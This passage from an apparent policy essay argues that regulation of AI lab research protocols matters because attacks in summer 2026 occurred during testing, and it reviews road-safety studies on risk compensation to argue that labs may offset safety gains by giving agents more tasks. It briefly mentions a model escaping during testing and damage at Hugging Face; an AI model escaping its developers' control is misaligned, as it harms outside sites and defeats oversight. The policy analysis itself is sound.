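Resilience is a weaker answer to accidents inside the labs. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the attacks of the summer of 2026 happened during research and testing, before anyone outside had access to the models. Adopting AI slowly doesn't protect businesses and governments from a model that escapes during testing. Stronger security at Hugging Face might have limited the damage there, but few websites could afford to defend themselves against every lab's best model. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. A government could require such protocols and also spend more on resilience.

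### Spending the safety gain

Successful restraint could also encourage people to take more risk. Rasmussen expected people to use up any extra safety margin. He wrote that when his colleagues tried to improve one part of a system, their efforts often "were compensated by people adapting to the change".

Cars provide the best-known evidence. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that compulsory safety equipment had not reduced American road deaths, because drivers took more risks in response. In *Target Risk* (1994), the psychologist Gerald Wilde described a trial in which a Munich taxi company fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes. Over three years these taxis had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers braked harder and cornered more sharply.

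Later studies mostly found a smaller effect, or none. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that American seat belt laws saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated. If the laws had made drivers more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but they did not rise significantly. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen found no sign that helmets made cyclists take more risks, three had mixed results, and the two that supported the idea came from the same laboratory.

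This evidence does not show that people always cancel out safety gains. They seem more likely to do so when they notice the protection and can profit from it, as a taxi driver can by driving faster. Frontier labs meet both conditions. OpenAI held back its largest training run while it improved its safeguards, so better safeguards would allow it to go ahead. That is how a safety framework should work, but it also means that a more capable model offsets some of the safety gain.

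Labs can lose a safety gain by using AI more. If better monitoring halves the chance of an accident on each task, and the lab then gives its agents three times as many tasks, it should expect 50% more accidents. Nobody has measured how much more labs use AI when it becomes safer, so regulators would need to track the total number of incidents as well as the rate per task.

The Munich company eventually reduced its accidents by making drivers pay part of the repair bills and threatening to dismiss those with the worst records. After it introduced these measures in the fourth year, the accident rate fell sharply across the fleet, whichever brakes the taxis had.
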